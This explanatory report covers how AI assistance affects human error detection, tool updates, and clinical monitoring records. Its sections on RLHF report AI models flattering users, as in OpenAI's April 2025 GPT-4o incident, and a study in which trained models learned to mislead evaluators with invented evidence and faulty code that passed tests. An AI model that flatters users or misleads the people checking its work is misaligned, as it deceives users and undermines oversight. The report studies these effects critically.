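People may also learn less about a task if they do it with AI from the start. Lenharo reports a randomised trial in which researchers at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task. All the engineers could search the web and read instructions, and the researchers also prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards about what they had learned, the AI group scored 50% on average and the others scored 67%.

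Those with AI did particularly badly on questions that asked them to diagnose errors in code. Engineers increasingly review code written by AI, which is hard for someone who can't work out why a program fails. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers supervising AI agents assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests, though such tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for.

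The trial measured learning rather than deskilling, because it did not test whether the engineers had lost any existing skills. They took the quiz right after the task, so it cannot show whether the gap would have closed after a few weeks of using the new material.

AI assistance does not always get in the way of learning. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) randomly split 24 surgical trainees into two groups and had them practise sewing up wounds in pig kidneys with a surgical robot. For one group, an AI model trained on videos of expert surgeons drew a line on the screen to show where an expert would move the instrument next. Both groups took their assessments without the line. In the final assessment, on day seven, trainees who had practised with the line did better on six of eight measures.

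The most likely reason for the difference is that the trainees still had to make every stitch themselves, with the line as an expert's example to follow, while an engineer with an AI assistant can have it write the code. But the two experiments differ in almost every other way, including the kind of skill, the length of practice and what the control group had to work with. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether the advantage lasted beyond the week or carried over to real operations. A fairer test of this explanation would give two groups of engineers the same assistant, but let it write code for one group and only give hints to the other.

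### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | Result | Cost | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the task to the person once, for ten minutes | Detection rose from about 35% to around 60% | 10 minutes out of 90 | The gain faded, and a reminder might have worked too |
| Return it twice | Detection stayed above its earlier level | 20 minutes out of 120 | Nobody followed the effect beyond the session |
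| Give the person nothing else to do | People caught nearly all the faults, however the program behaved | The person's full attention | People may not keep this up for a whole shift |
| Teach physicians about AI | Faulty advice still made their reasoning worse | 20 hours per physician | No untrained group for comparison |

Returning the task to the person has the best-documented drawbacks. It takes time, and people who take over one task have less attention for others. In the 1992 report, people were better at watching the dials when a program handled the joystick or the fuel, though this benefit shrank with practice. A radiologist who read every ninth case without AI would still keep most of the time the AI saves.

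However, the remedy has been tested this way only with dials. It got people to look at the dials again, which was enough to find the fault, but looking is often not enough to find a tumour.

Asking people to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's is a popular suggestion, and the weekly coffee bet at the RadPlan hospital was a version of it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. This is a good reason to expect the remedy to help, but it doesn't show how many more errors people would catch. If someone has to do the whole task first, the AI saves them no time on it, so the remedy suits a sample of cases or the most dangerous ones better than routine work. Forming only a quick first impression would take less time, but people might abandon it more easily.

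Designers could also try to show people when to be suspicious. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial that began in January 2026, with a planned enrolment of 50 physicians. Physicians learn how accurate the language model generally is, and a colour on each suggestion shows how confident they should be in it. If this works, it should take almost no extra time, since physicians could save their effort for the doubtful cases. But the colours can help only if the model's errors mostly fall among the suggestions marked as doubtful, and an error with a reassuring colour might be harder to catch than one with no colour.

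Sánchez is sceptical of a more familiar remedy, having the AI explain itself. Many explanations are approximations that another program produces after the prediction, and different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same result. A persuasive explanation may make people trust the AI more without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

### What a laboratory leaves out

The dial experiments lasted about two hours per person, and the surgical trainees practised for a week. Those periods are long enough for people to stop checking, but too short for deskilling or workflow lock-in. Such short experiments may also exaggerate some problems, because people who use a tool for months have time to learn where it goes wrong. The radiologists who read 50 mammograms had little chance to learn this, and because the researchers chose the errors, there may have been no pattern to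 learn.

Researchers use more errors than people would meet at work, because a realistic error rate would require too many cases. In the mammography experiment, 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong. If only 1% had been wrong, each radiologist would have had to read about 1,200 mammograms to meet 12 errors. Frequent errors may put people on their guard, so that they catch a larger share than they would in a clinic. But frequent errors also make the total harm look much greater than it would be in practice. If inexperienced radiologists responded just as they did in the experiment, they would choose the right category for about 62% of mammograms at the experiment's error rate, and for about 79% if 1% of suggestions were wrong.

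Missing an error in an experiment has no consequences, and it is hard to predict what difference this makes. A radiologist might check more carefully when a patient's life depends on it, but the queues and interruptions of a real clinic, which most experiments lack, might make them less careful.

None of these experiments compared adapting the users with adapting the tool. In the group with varying reliability, the tool changed on a fixed schedule, not because anyone was trying to improve it. Researchers could make the comparison by giving several clinics the same imperfect AI and then randomly assigning each clinic to one of three changes. Some would have their staff read one case in ten without the AI, some would get a version with fewer errors, and some would do both. A few months later, every clinic would read the same cases with planted errors, and then another set without the AI. The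 test cases would have to include some that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, because users have learned not to look for those errors.

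## What happens when the tool is revised

An update can make a tool more accurate and still lead to more mistakes if the new errors appear where users have stopped checking. The risk depends partly on the reason for the update.

Developers often revise a tool to correct its errors, for example by retraining a model so that it misses fewer tumours. Users then have fewer errors to catch, but they may not know where the remaining ones are.

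Other revisions fit the tool to the workflow. The makers of the sepsis alert TREWS held back alerts until there was a sign of organ failure, and researchers added colleagues' notes to the RadPlan display. Such changes affect what people know when they judge an output and how long they have to judge it, so they can make errors easier or harder to catch even if the predictions stay the same. For example, errors may be harder to catch if a hospital moves an alert to a screen that only one person sees.

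A developer can also fit a tool to its users' preferences by training it on the answers people approve of or by letting it store information about each user. This is probably the riskiest of the three for error detection, because people also approve of mistakes they don't notice, and training then rewards those mistakes.

### A better tool and a worse result

Suppose a tool assesses 100 scans and gets 20 wrong. All 20 show patients with metal implants. The user has learned to check such scans and corrects every error, so all 100 final results are right. The developer then releases a version that gets only 10 wrong, but all 10 are ordinary scans of the kind the user has learned to accept. The user keeps rechecking the implant scans, which the tool now gets right, and misses the 10 new errors.

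| Version | Tool right on its own | Errors the user corrects | Final result right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| New, with errors in ordinary scans | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| New, with errors only in implant scans | 90 | 10 | 100 |

A developer who tested the two new versions without a user would see no difference between them.

An incompatible update does the most harm to the users who knew the old tool best. The loss here is this large only because the user was so good at catching the old errors. A user who caught half of them would have got 90 cases right both before and after the update. One who caught only a third, about the rate in the dial experiments when the program's reliability was steady, would have improved from about 87 to 90.

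The harm may also be temporary. Once the user learns which ordinary scans the new version gets wrong, they can get all 100 right again with half as many corrections as before. How long this takes depends on how soon they find out about the errors.

### Marvin and the boxes

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested this with people in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a short version of their paper *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). They paid online workers to play a game in which an AI called Marvin labelled box-like objects as defective or not. A player could accept Marvin's label, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer but earned nothing.

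Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a player who accepted every label would only break even. To earn money, players had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as those that were both blue and square.

After 75 of the 150 objects, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. In one group, the update was compatible. For example, Marvin might now be wrong only about small blue squares. In another group, the update was incompatible, so Marvin started making mistakes on objects it had previously labelled correctly. Players with the compatible update did better than players with no update, while those with the incompatible update did worse, even though their Marvin was more accurate.

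The payments help explain why. A player who knew exactly when to trust the old Marvin could expect to earn $3.20 from 100 objects. If all 15 of the new version's errors fell on objects where the player was used to trusting Marvin, the same habits would earn 20 cents. With a compatible update, those habits would still earn $3.20, and a player who noticed the improvement could earn $3.40.

The game was harder than most real work in one way, because the researchers assigned the correct labels at random, so players could not judge an object by looking at it. The child-welfare hotline workers had their own information about each case. But the game was also easier, because players saw the result of each decision immediately. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, points out that performance eventually recovers after such an update, but the period of relearning could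 be dangerous in medicine.

### Measuring and training for compatibility

Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility by taking the cases the old version got right and calculating what share of them the new version also gets right:

compatibility score = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

In the invented example, the old tool got 80 scans right. The version with errors in ordinary scans gets 70 of those right, so it scores 87.5%, while the version with errors only in implant scans scores 100%.

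This score counts every case equally, whereas what Bansal and colleagues call local compatibility covers only the cases where a particular user trusts the tool. Developers with thousands of users can hardly track when each one trusts the tool, so the overall score is a practical substitute. An update that scores 100% is safe for every user, whichever cases they trust the tool on.

Ordinary retraining can produce much lower compatibility scores. The researchers trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000, using data on reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. For hospital deaths, one simple kind of model improved from 0.68 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But its compatibility score was 40%, so the new model was wrong in 60% of the cases the old one had got right. A small neural network trained on the same data had a compatibility score of 76%. Going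 from 200 examples to 5,000 is a bigger change than most updates, but these results show that a developer cannot infer compatibility from a rise in accuracy.

Developers can train a new model directly for compatibility with the old one. Training normally works by reducing a penalty, L, for wrong predictions. Bansal and colleagues added a second penalty, D, for wrong predictions on cases the old model got right, making the total L + λD. If λ is zero, the old model has no effect on training. As λ rises, training penalises new errors more heavily relative to errors the old model also made. In their tests, the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only a little, but pushing for very high compatibility could reduce it a lot.

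They also tried training the new model to imitate the old one. But a model trained this way tends to copy the old one's mistakes as well as its successes, whereas one trained with the penalty D can correct those mistakes.

### Updates to language models

In research on language models, a "negative flip" is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong. This rate is 100% minus the compatibility score, or 12.5% in the invented example.

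That paper tested whether signals available while a model is answering could predict which answers had got worse since the last version. None did so universally, so a developer can't rely on a single signal to find the answers an update has made worse. A hospital or firm would do better to keep a few hundred of its own past cases with known answers and run the old and new versions on them before switching.

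This test would need to be repeated when other parts of the system change. Many office assistants look up documents before they answer, and *RAGFlip* (2026) measures the negative flips that occur when only the search component is replaced. An accountant might find that the assistant now gives a wrong answer to a question it used to answer correctly, although the firm still uses the same language model.

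*RAGFlip* also describes a possible remedy from Schumann and colleagues (2024), who blended the numerical weights of the old and new models. This reduced negative flips while keeping gains from the update. Blending requires access to both sets of weights, which the developer has but most customers do not.

### What to tell users

If some incompatibility remains, the developer can at least tell users about it. In the invented example, the user could get all 100 cases right if told that the new version now makes mistakes on a particular kind of ordinary scan. A notice saying only that the new version is "more accurate" would be true, but might lead the user to check even less. The developer can write the more specific notice only if the new errors have something in common and somebody has found out what it is.

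Showing people the difference may work better than describing it. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had participants watch a software agent collect coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. Participants corrected its moves, and the system then chose a new version that agreed with their corrections as closely as possible. The researchers told participants that the new version could still be worse overall, but participants tended to assume their feedback had helped.

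Some participants then saw the old and new versions side by side on the board where the two versions' scores differed most. They were significantly better at telling whether the update had helped, and the demonstrations were particularly useful when the update had done harm. Other participants saw both versions on a random board or on the one they had just corrected. A control group received only a text notice and could not reject the update, so the study does not cleanly compare a notice with a demonstration.

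A radiology department could do something similar by showing staff the ten past scans on which two versions of the tool disagreed most. But the researchers could pick the most revealing board because they knew the correct score for every move. The department would need scans with confirmed diagnoses, and those might not include any that show a rare new error.

Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for users' inability to understand how or why an update has changed a system. It can affect people even on days without an update. If two hospitals have each retrained the same diagnostic tool on their own patients, a doctor who works at both may get different answers for identical cases, and cannot assume that the more recent version is right.

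### When users' approval trains the tool

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers or choose between them. Developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, then train the original model to score well on it. The method is useful for qualities that are hard to define, such as clarity, but people can judge only what they notice.

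Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. Users notice 12 of the mistakes and approve the other 88 answers. Training might teach the model to answer those 12 questions correctly, which leaves 8 unnoticed errors. Or it might teach the model to make the 12 wrong answers more convincing, which leaves all 20 errors unnoticed. Approval rises to 100% either way, so a developer who looks only at approval cannot tell which happened.

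### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users or flattered them when this was not warranted. The updated model also encouraged people's anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation.

OpenAI had combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and more recent data, each of which looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that users' stored memories sometimes made the problem worse, though it had no evidence that they did so broadly. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy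 in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before the launch, the model generally did well in automated tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it, but this was weak evidence of quality, since people are likely to like a model that flatters them. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

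The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The collision-avoidance revision, by comparison, took years to reach every cockpit. A developer that runs its software centrally can spread a fault to all its users in a day and withdraw it almost as quickly.

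OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user tests look good. It would give more weight to experts' impressions and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce even small updates and describe their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, so users had no particular reason to watch for problems.

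OpenAI was candid about overruling its testers, but it called its explanation of the cause an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed. The thumbs-up signal may therefore deserve less blame than it usually gets.

### An experiment on misled evaluators, and its flaws

A well-argued wrong answer is harder to spot than flattery, which is fairly easy to recognise once someone points it out. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human feedback produces more such answers, using small models that are now long out of date.

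The researchers used two tasks to compare each model before and after training on rewards meant to resemble human judgement. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and an evaluator had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program and an evaluator had ten minutes to test it.

Evaluators approved more answers after training, but the answers were hardly more accurate. When the reward came from a general model of human preferences, evaluators accepted 47% of wrong answers before training and 70% after, counting only questions that the model got wrong both times. For programs, the figure rose from 30% to 48%. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

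Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reanalysed the training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious problems. The software had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained, and the reward model was never given the passage at all. The model being trained could therefore seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model had no good way to recognise one, so persuasion was the main way to score well.

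Chandna and colleagues restored the full passages, switched to a newer language model, let it reason before answering, and repeated the training with the general reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they cut the passages short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part of Wen and colleagues' experiment that used human evaluators, or retrain the models for programming, where the software had also cut off about a third of the problems. The original experiment is therefore still evidence that people can be worse at judging a model after it has been trained this way, but it is poor evidence that properly run training usually has this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and say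 this has happened in products trained on users' reactions.

The reanalysis suggests that the effect of training on approval depends heavily on what the people or models giving it can see. If a radiologist approves an AI's report before anyone knows the diagnosis, training on that approval rewards reports that look right. Training is more likely to reward accurate reports if the radiologist rates them after a biopsy.

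### Do people prefer agreement?

Training on preferences would produce sycophancy most directly if people consistently preferred answers that agreed with them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked three large sets of human judgements and found only a weak preference for agreement. In the set where it was strongest, the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the two 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable 24.9% of the time. In the set where it was weakest, this was 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference was often strongest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

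Developers increasingly use another AI model to do the grading, which can introduce the problem in a different way. Researchers at Meta asked a model to write grading instructions for values such as empathy and supportiveness. Its instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that avoided correcting users' factual errors. The researchers chose 20 values because they were likely to have this effect, then trained a small model separately to favour each value or its opposite. Models trained to favour the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained to favour the opposites. The difference is small, but it appeared for all 20 values and grew during training.

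In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) found that training models to be warmer made them give more wrong answers, especially when users had stated a belief. A hospital that asked for a friendlier assistant might therefore get one less likely to tell staff they were mistaken.

### Memory and the user's own mistakes

A tool can also adapt to each user after training. Many assistants store facts about a user and add them to later conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on about 3,300 messages written for invented users, each containing a claim that did not deserve simple agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. A profile of somebody else made little difference, which suggests that the match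 with the user, not just the extra text, caused the increase.

Every model moved in the same direction, but the change ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Models also agreed more with users who signalled that they did not want to hear disagreement, so the people who most need correcting may be the least likely to be corrected. Without any profile, models agreed inappropriately in 34% of cases where users signalled this, compared with 14% where users seemed open to disagreement.

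Real conversations gave similar results, but the effect varied by model. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks. They then gave five models information from those conversations and asked for advice on personal disputes. Adding a memory profile increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT 5.1, so developers may be able to avoid the problem.

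It can arise from what a memory system stores. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, generated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, stored them in three commercial memory systems and later asked the models a related question. They counted how often a model that would otherwise have answered correctly switched to the user's mistaken answer. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it had the whole earlier conversation and 41.2% of the time with the memory system Mem0. On science questions, the rates were 1.1% and 3.5%.

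Bensal and colleagues traced much of the effect to the short notes that memory systems extract, which can keep the user's claim but omit the assistant's correction. With Mem0, challenging the misconception made little difference, but if the user had admitted the mistake, the rate on moral questions fell from about 42% to 7%. Storing the assistant's replies or a summary of the whole conversation also reduced the problem substantially.

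Errors may be harder to detect if users take the assistant's agreement as independent confirmation. Suppose an analyst tells an assistant in March that a supplier is financially sound, then asks it for a risk assessment in June. If the assistant stored that remark and repeats it as a finding, the analyst has learned nothing new but may feel more certain. The physicians at Duke faced a similar problem when their own test orders contributed to a sepsis alert.

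Users may also misremember what they told the assistant. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes tests of whether a model will go along with a user's memory that is not in its records. An assistant that did so could confirm that the analyst had checked the supplier's accounts in March when no check took place. *PersistBench* (2026) tests a case in which stored memories describe the user as an expert. An assistant that deferred to such users would be least useful to senior staff, who may have few colleagues willing to contradict them.

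Memory can also help. When the user's stored belief was correct, it corrected 72 to 87% of the models' wrong answers on moral questions and 38 to 43% on science questions. Switching memory off entirely would lose this benefit. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving profiles out when a task calls for factual correction, so a firm might let an assistant remember how an analyst likes reports laid out but not what the analyst thinks of a supplier.

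These studies measured models' responses, mostly to invented users or set questions. They did not test whether clinicians or analysts who use a personalised assistant for months catch fewer errors.

### Why tools still need revising

Even if no one revises a tool, its errors can change in ways users don't expect. Hatherley describes how a model can become less accurate because the world around it changes, for example when a hospital replaces its record software or a wealthier population moves into the area and brings different patterns of disease. Users' knowledge of the tool then goes out of date, with no update to prompt them to check. In medicine, rules for approving device changes also affect how soon a developer can respond.

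A revision that makes fewer errors can be worth some incompatibility, as it was in the invented example for users who caught less than half of the old errors. Removing false alarms can also help. If a revision removed half of the false alarms from TREWS without losing any real cases, the share of evaluated alerts that clinicians confirmed would rise from 38% to 55%. Staff would have fewer interruptions and less reason to dismiss a warning without looking.

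A revision can also make a tool's limits more visible. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a way to let a model that answers questions about images decline those that have no answer. The method keeps the existing model and adds only the option to withhold its answer. The researchers used separate test images to set the threshold for withholding, to limit how many correct answers the model would lose.

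A revision that only makes the tool decline cases it used to answer cannot replace a right answer with a wrong one. It can withhold an answer the user relied on, but the user will notice. Suppose the tool declines 5 cases out of 100, and would have got 3 of them wrong. Staff have to do all 5 themselves, including the 2 that the tool would have got right, but they know which cases need their attention.

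## What monitoring records show and hide

When people act on a tool's predictions, they change the records used to judge it. This effect, called outcome feedback, can make an accurate tool look poor or a poor one look accurate.

### Adding back the prevented cases

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 would deteriorate without extra treatment. A model flags 80 of those 100 and 120 of the other 900. Its sensitivity, the share of real cases it flags, is 80%, and 40% of its alerts are right.

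Staff then treat everyone the model flags, and the treatment prevents half of the 80 deteriorations. The records now show 40 events among the flagged patients and 20 among the rest. Measured sensitivity falls to 40 out of 60, or 67%, and an event follows only 20% of alerts, even though the model is as accurate as before and its alerts led to treatment that helped 40 patients.

Records can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose the treatment prevents nothing, and staff diagnose all 80 cases the model flagged but only 10 of the 20 it missed, because nobody had a reason to look for the others. Sensitivity then appears to be 80 out of 90, or 89%, when it is actually 80 out of 100, or 80%.

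| | Truth | Treatment prevents half of the flagged cases | Staff never diagnose half of the unflagged cases | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded events among flagged patients | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Recorded events among the rest | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 67% | 89% | 80% |
| Alerts followed by an event | 40% | 20% | 40% | 20% |

In the last column, the two distortions happen to cancel out, so sensitivity looks correct even though the records are missing half the cases.

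The second column would look the same if the model were worse and the treatment had no effect. For example, the records would be identical if 60 patients deteriorated regardless of treatment and the model flagged 200 patients, including 40 of those 60. To tell these situations apart, the hospital needs to know how many extra patients staff treated because of the alerts and how much the treatment helped.

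Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction that uses this information. In the simple case above, it amounts to adding the prevented events back in:

corrected sensitivity = (flagged events + prevented events) ÷ (all events + prevented events) = (40 + 40) ÷ (60 + 40) = 80%

corrected share of alerts that are right = (flagged events + prevented events) ÷ alerts = (40 + 40) ÷ 200 = 40%

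In simulations where the model's true accuracy never changed, a rise of 16 percentage points in the share of patients receiving treatment left measured sensitivity about 40% below its true value and the measured share of correct alerts about 65% below. The method's corrected figures stayed close to the true values.

A real hospital would have to estimate how many events the treatment prevented, which requires a good estimate of its effect. If the hospital assumed the treatment worked when it did not, the correction would make a mediocre model look good. The method also covers only tools that make one prediction per patient and influence staff only through alerts, so it excludes a sepsis model that recalculates its score every 15 minutes.

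The share of unflagged patients who stayed well needs no correction for treatment, because treating the flagged patients does not change it. Of the 800 patients the model did not flag, 780 stayed well. But missed diagnoses inflate the recorded share. If 10 of the 20 who became ill were never diagnosed, the records would show 790 staying well.

### Predictions that bring about their own outcome

A useful model looks worse when staff prevent the outcomes it predicts, but a harmful model can look excellent if its predictions lead staff to withhold treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example about ECMO, a machine that puts oxygen into the blood outside the body. Doctors decide not to offer ECMO to patients whose chance of survival is below 10%. A model estimates 9% for a patient with severe lung failure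 who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient does not get ECMO and dies. After several years of this, the developer retrains the model, and it now estimates a 0% chance of survival for such patients. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the records would not show whether it could now help them, because they contain no transplant patients who received it.

No user would see an error here, since the patients who were predicted to die did die. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows mathematically that a model can harm patients in this way and still distinguish well between those who live and those who die. It also shows that if a model's estimated risks match the observed rates both before and after deployment, the model is not useful for deciding on treatment. If 30% of the patients with an estimated risk of 30% died before anyone used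 the model, and 30% still die now, using it has not helped that group. A fall in measured accuracy can therefore mean either that using the model has helped patients or that the model has got worse.

### Retraining on altered records

Developers often respond to a fall in accuracy by retraining the model on recent data. Suppose the hospital in the first example treats anyone whose estimated risk is above 30%, and the model cannot distinguish between the 200 flagged patients, whose true risk without treatment is 40%. After a year of treatment, the records show that 40 of them deteriorated, so the retrained model estimates their risk at 20% and stops flagging them. The next year nobody treats them and 80 deteriorate. If the developer retrains the model again, the estimate returns to 40% and the alerts resume.

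*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) describes a similar yearly cycle, in which doctors receive a model's risk scores in January and the developer trains a replacement model in December on that year's data. The replacement estimates how patients fare when doctors already have a score, but a doctor deciding whether to act needs to know how the patient would fare without action.

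Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* describes a study by Vaid and colleagues (2023) that simulated the problem with data from 130,000 critical care admissions at two institutions, in New York and Boston. They looked at models that predict death or acute kidney injury in the first five days of intensive care. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the size of the losses:

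| Simulated situation | Loss |
|---|---|
| The hospital uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | The model loses 9 to 39% of its specificity |
| The hospital uses a kidney-injury model, then builds a new model to predict death | The new model loses 8 to 15% of its specificity |
| The hospital uses both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28% |

Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly leaves unflagged, so lower specificity means more false alarms. In the invented example, the model left 780 of 900 such patients unflagged and raised 120 false alarms. A proportional loss in specificity of 9% would increase the false alarms to about 190, and a loss of 39% would increase them to about 424.

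The second situation in the table is the most awkward, because the team building the new model may not know that the records already reflect the use of an older model. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so the records show a weaker link between early signs of kidney trouble and death than they would without the older model.

The ranges are wide, and they come from simulations in which acting on a prediction changes the patient's outcome. If clinicians ignore most alerts, or the treatment does little, the records change less and retraining does less damage. The most effective tools are therefore the hardest to retrain. But never retraining isn't safe either, because patients and treatments also change for other reasons.

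### Corrections and what they cost

Ansari and colleagues explain why giving the model data on who was treated can backfire. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, so a model may learn to associate treatment with danger and raise its risk estimate for patients whom treatment has just made safer. Leaving treated patients out of the data does not work either, because those who remain are mostly the ones doctors weren't worried about.

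A cleaner solution is a hold-out set, a group of patients for whom the hospital does not use the model. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that safe updating requires recent data on ordinary care without the model, which such a group can supply. But these patients go without the model's help. In the invented example, a random hold-out of 100 patients would include about 8 whom the model would have flagged correctly, and 4 of those would have a deterioration that treatment could have prevented.

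Even then, the hospital would learn little, because if the model's hidden predictions were right for 8 out of 10 cases, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. A hold-out of 1,000 patients would narrow this to roughly 71% to 87%, but about 40 people would deteriorate unnecessarily. The ethical objection to a hold-out gets stronger as evidence for the tool accumulates and staff come to rely on it, so the best time to run one is early.

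A randomised trial offers similar data, and *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) describes a way to use both halves of the trial to measure a model's accuracy. The method reweights the treated patients so that, as a group, they resemble untreated patients. Balcarcel and colleagues also recommend models that estimate a patient's outcome under each possible treatment, ideally using trial data. A doctor could learn from such a model that a transplant patient has a 9% chance without ECMO and perhaps a much better one with it, which is more useful for the decision than a single forecast.

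All of these methods work better if the hospital knows which patients the model affected. Vaid recommends that health systems start recording this promptly. Staff would need to log that an alert appeared, that somebody saw it, and what that person did differently. The change in care is hard to capture when a nurse and a physician settle the matter by phone.

### The Epic sepsis model

The public history of Epic Systems' widely used sepsis model includes outside criticism, followed by revision and retesting. Epic, which makes electronic record software for hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic had developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters.

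In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a study of Epic's model across 38,455 hospital stays. They measured accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported.

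Epic argued in response that attending physicians and nurses should use a higher alert threshold, which would reduce false alarms. But changing the threshold does not change the AUC. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong but objects that it relied on billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise. Hospitals rarely bill for sepsis that nobody recognised, so billing codes may also leave out some of the cases where a warning would have helped most.

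Later test results varied widely from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside studies. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

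In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest that part of the problem was the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor. A high score could then reflect a doctor's own suspicion of sepsis, as with Sepsis Watch at Duke.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a more flexible method that combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, while the first version ran silently on the same patients. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13 to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14% for the first.

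The revision clearly made the model more accurate, but outcome feedback could have exaggerated the gain. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and the patient showed signs of organ failure. Staff saw alerts only from the new version. If an alert prompted a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics, the patient could count as a case the new version had predicted correctly.

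Wong and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the overall rate of sepsis did not change when the new version arrived. This is reassuring but not conclusive. If the alerts led staff to investigate 20 more flagged patients and 20 fewer unflagged ones, the overall rate might stay the same while the model's measured accuracy rose.

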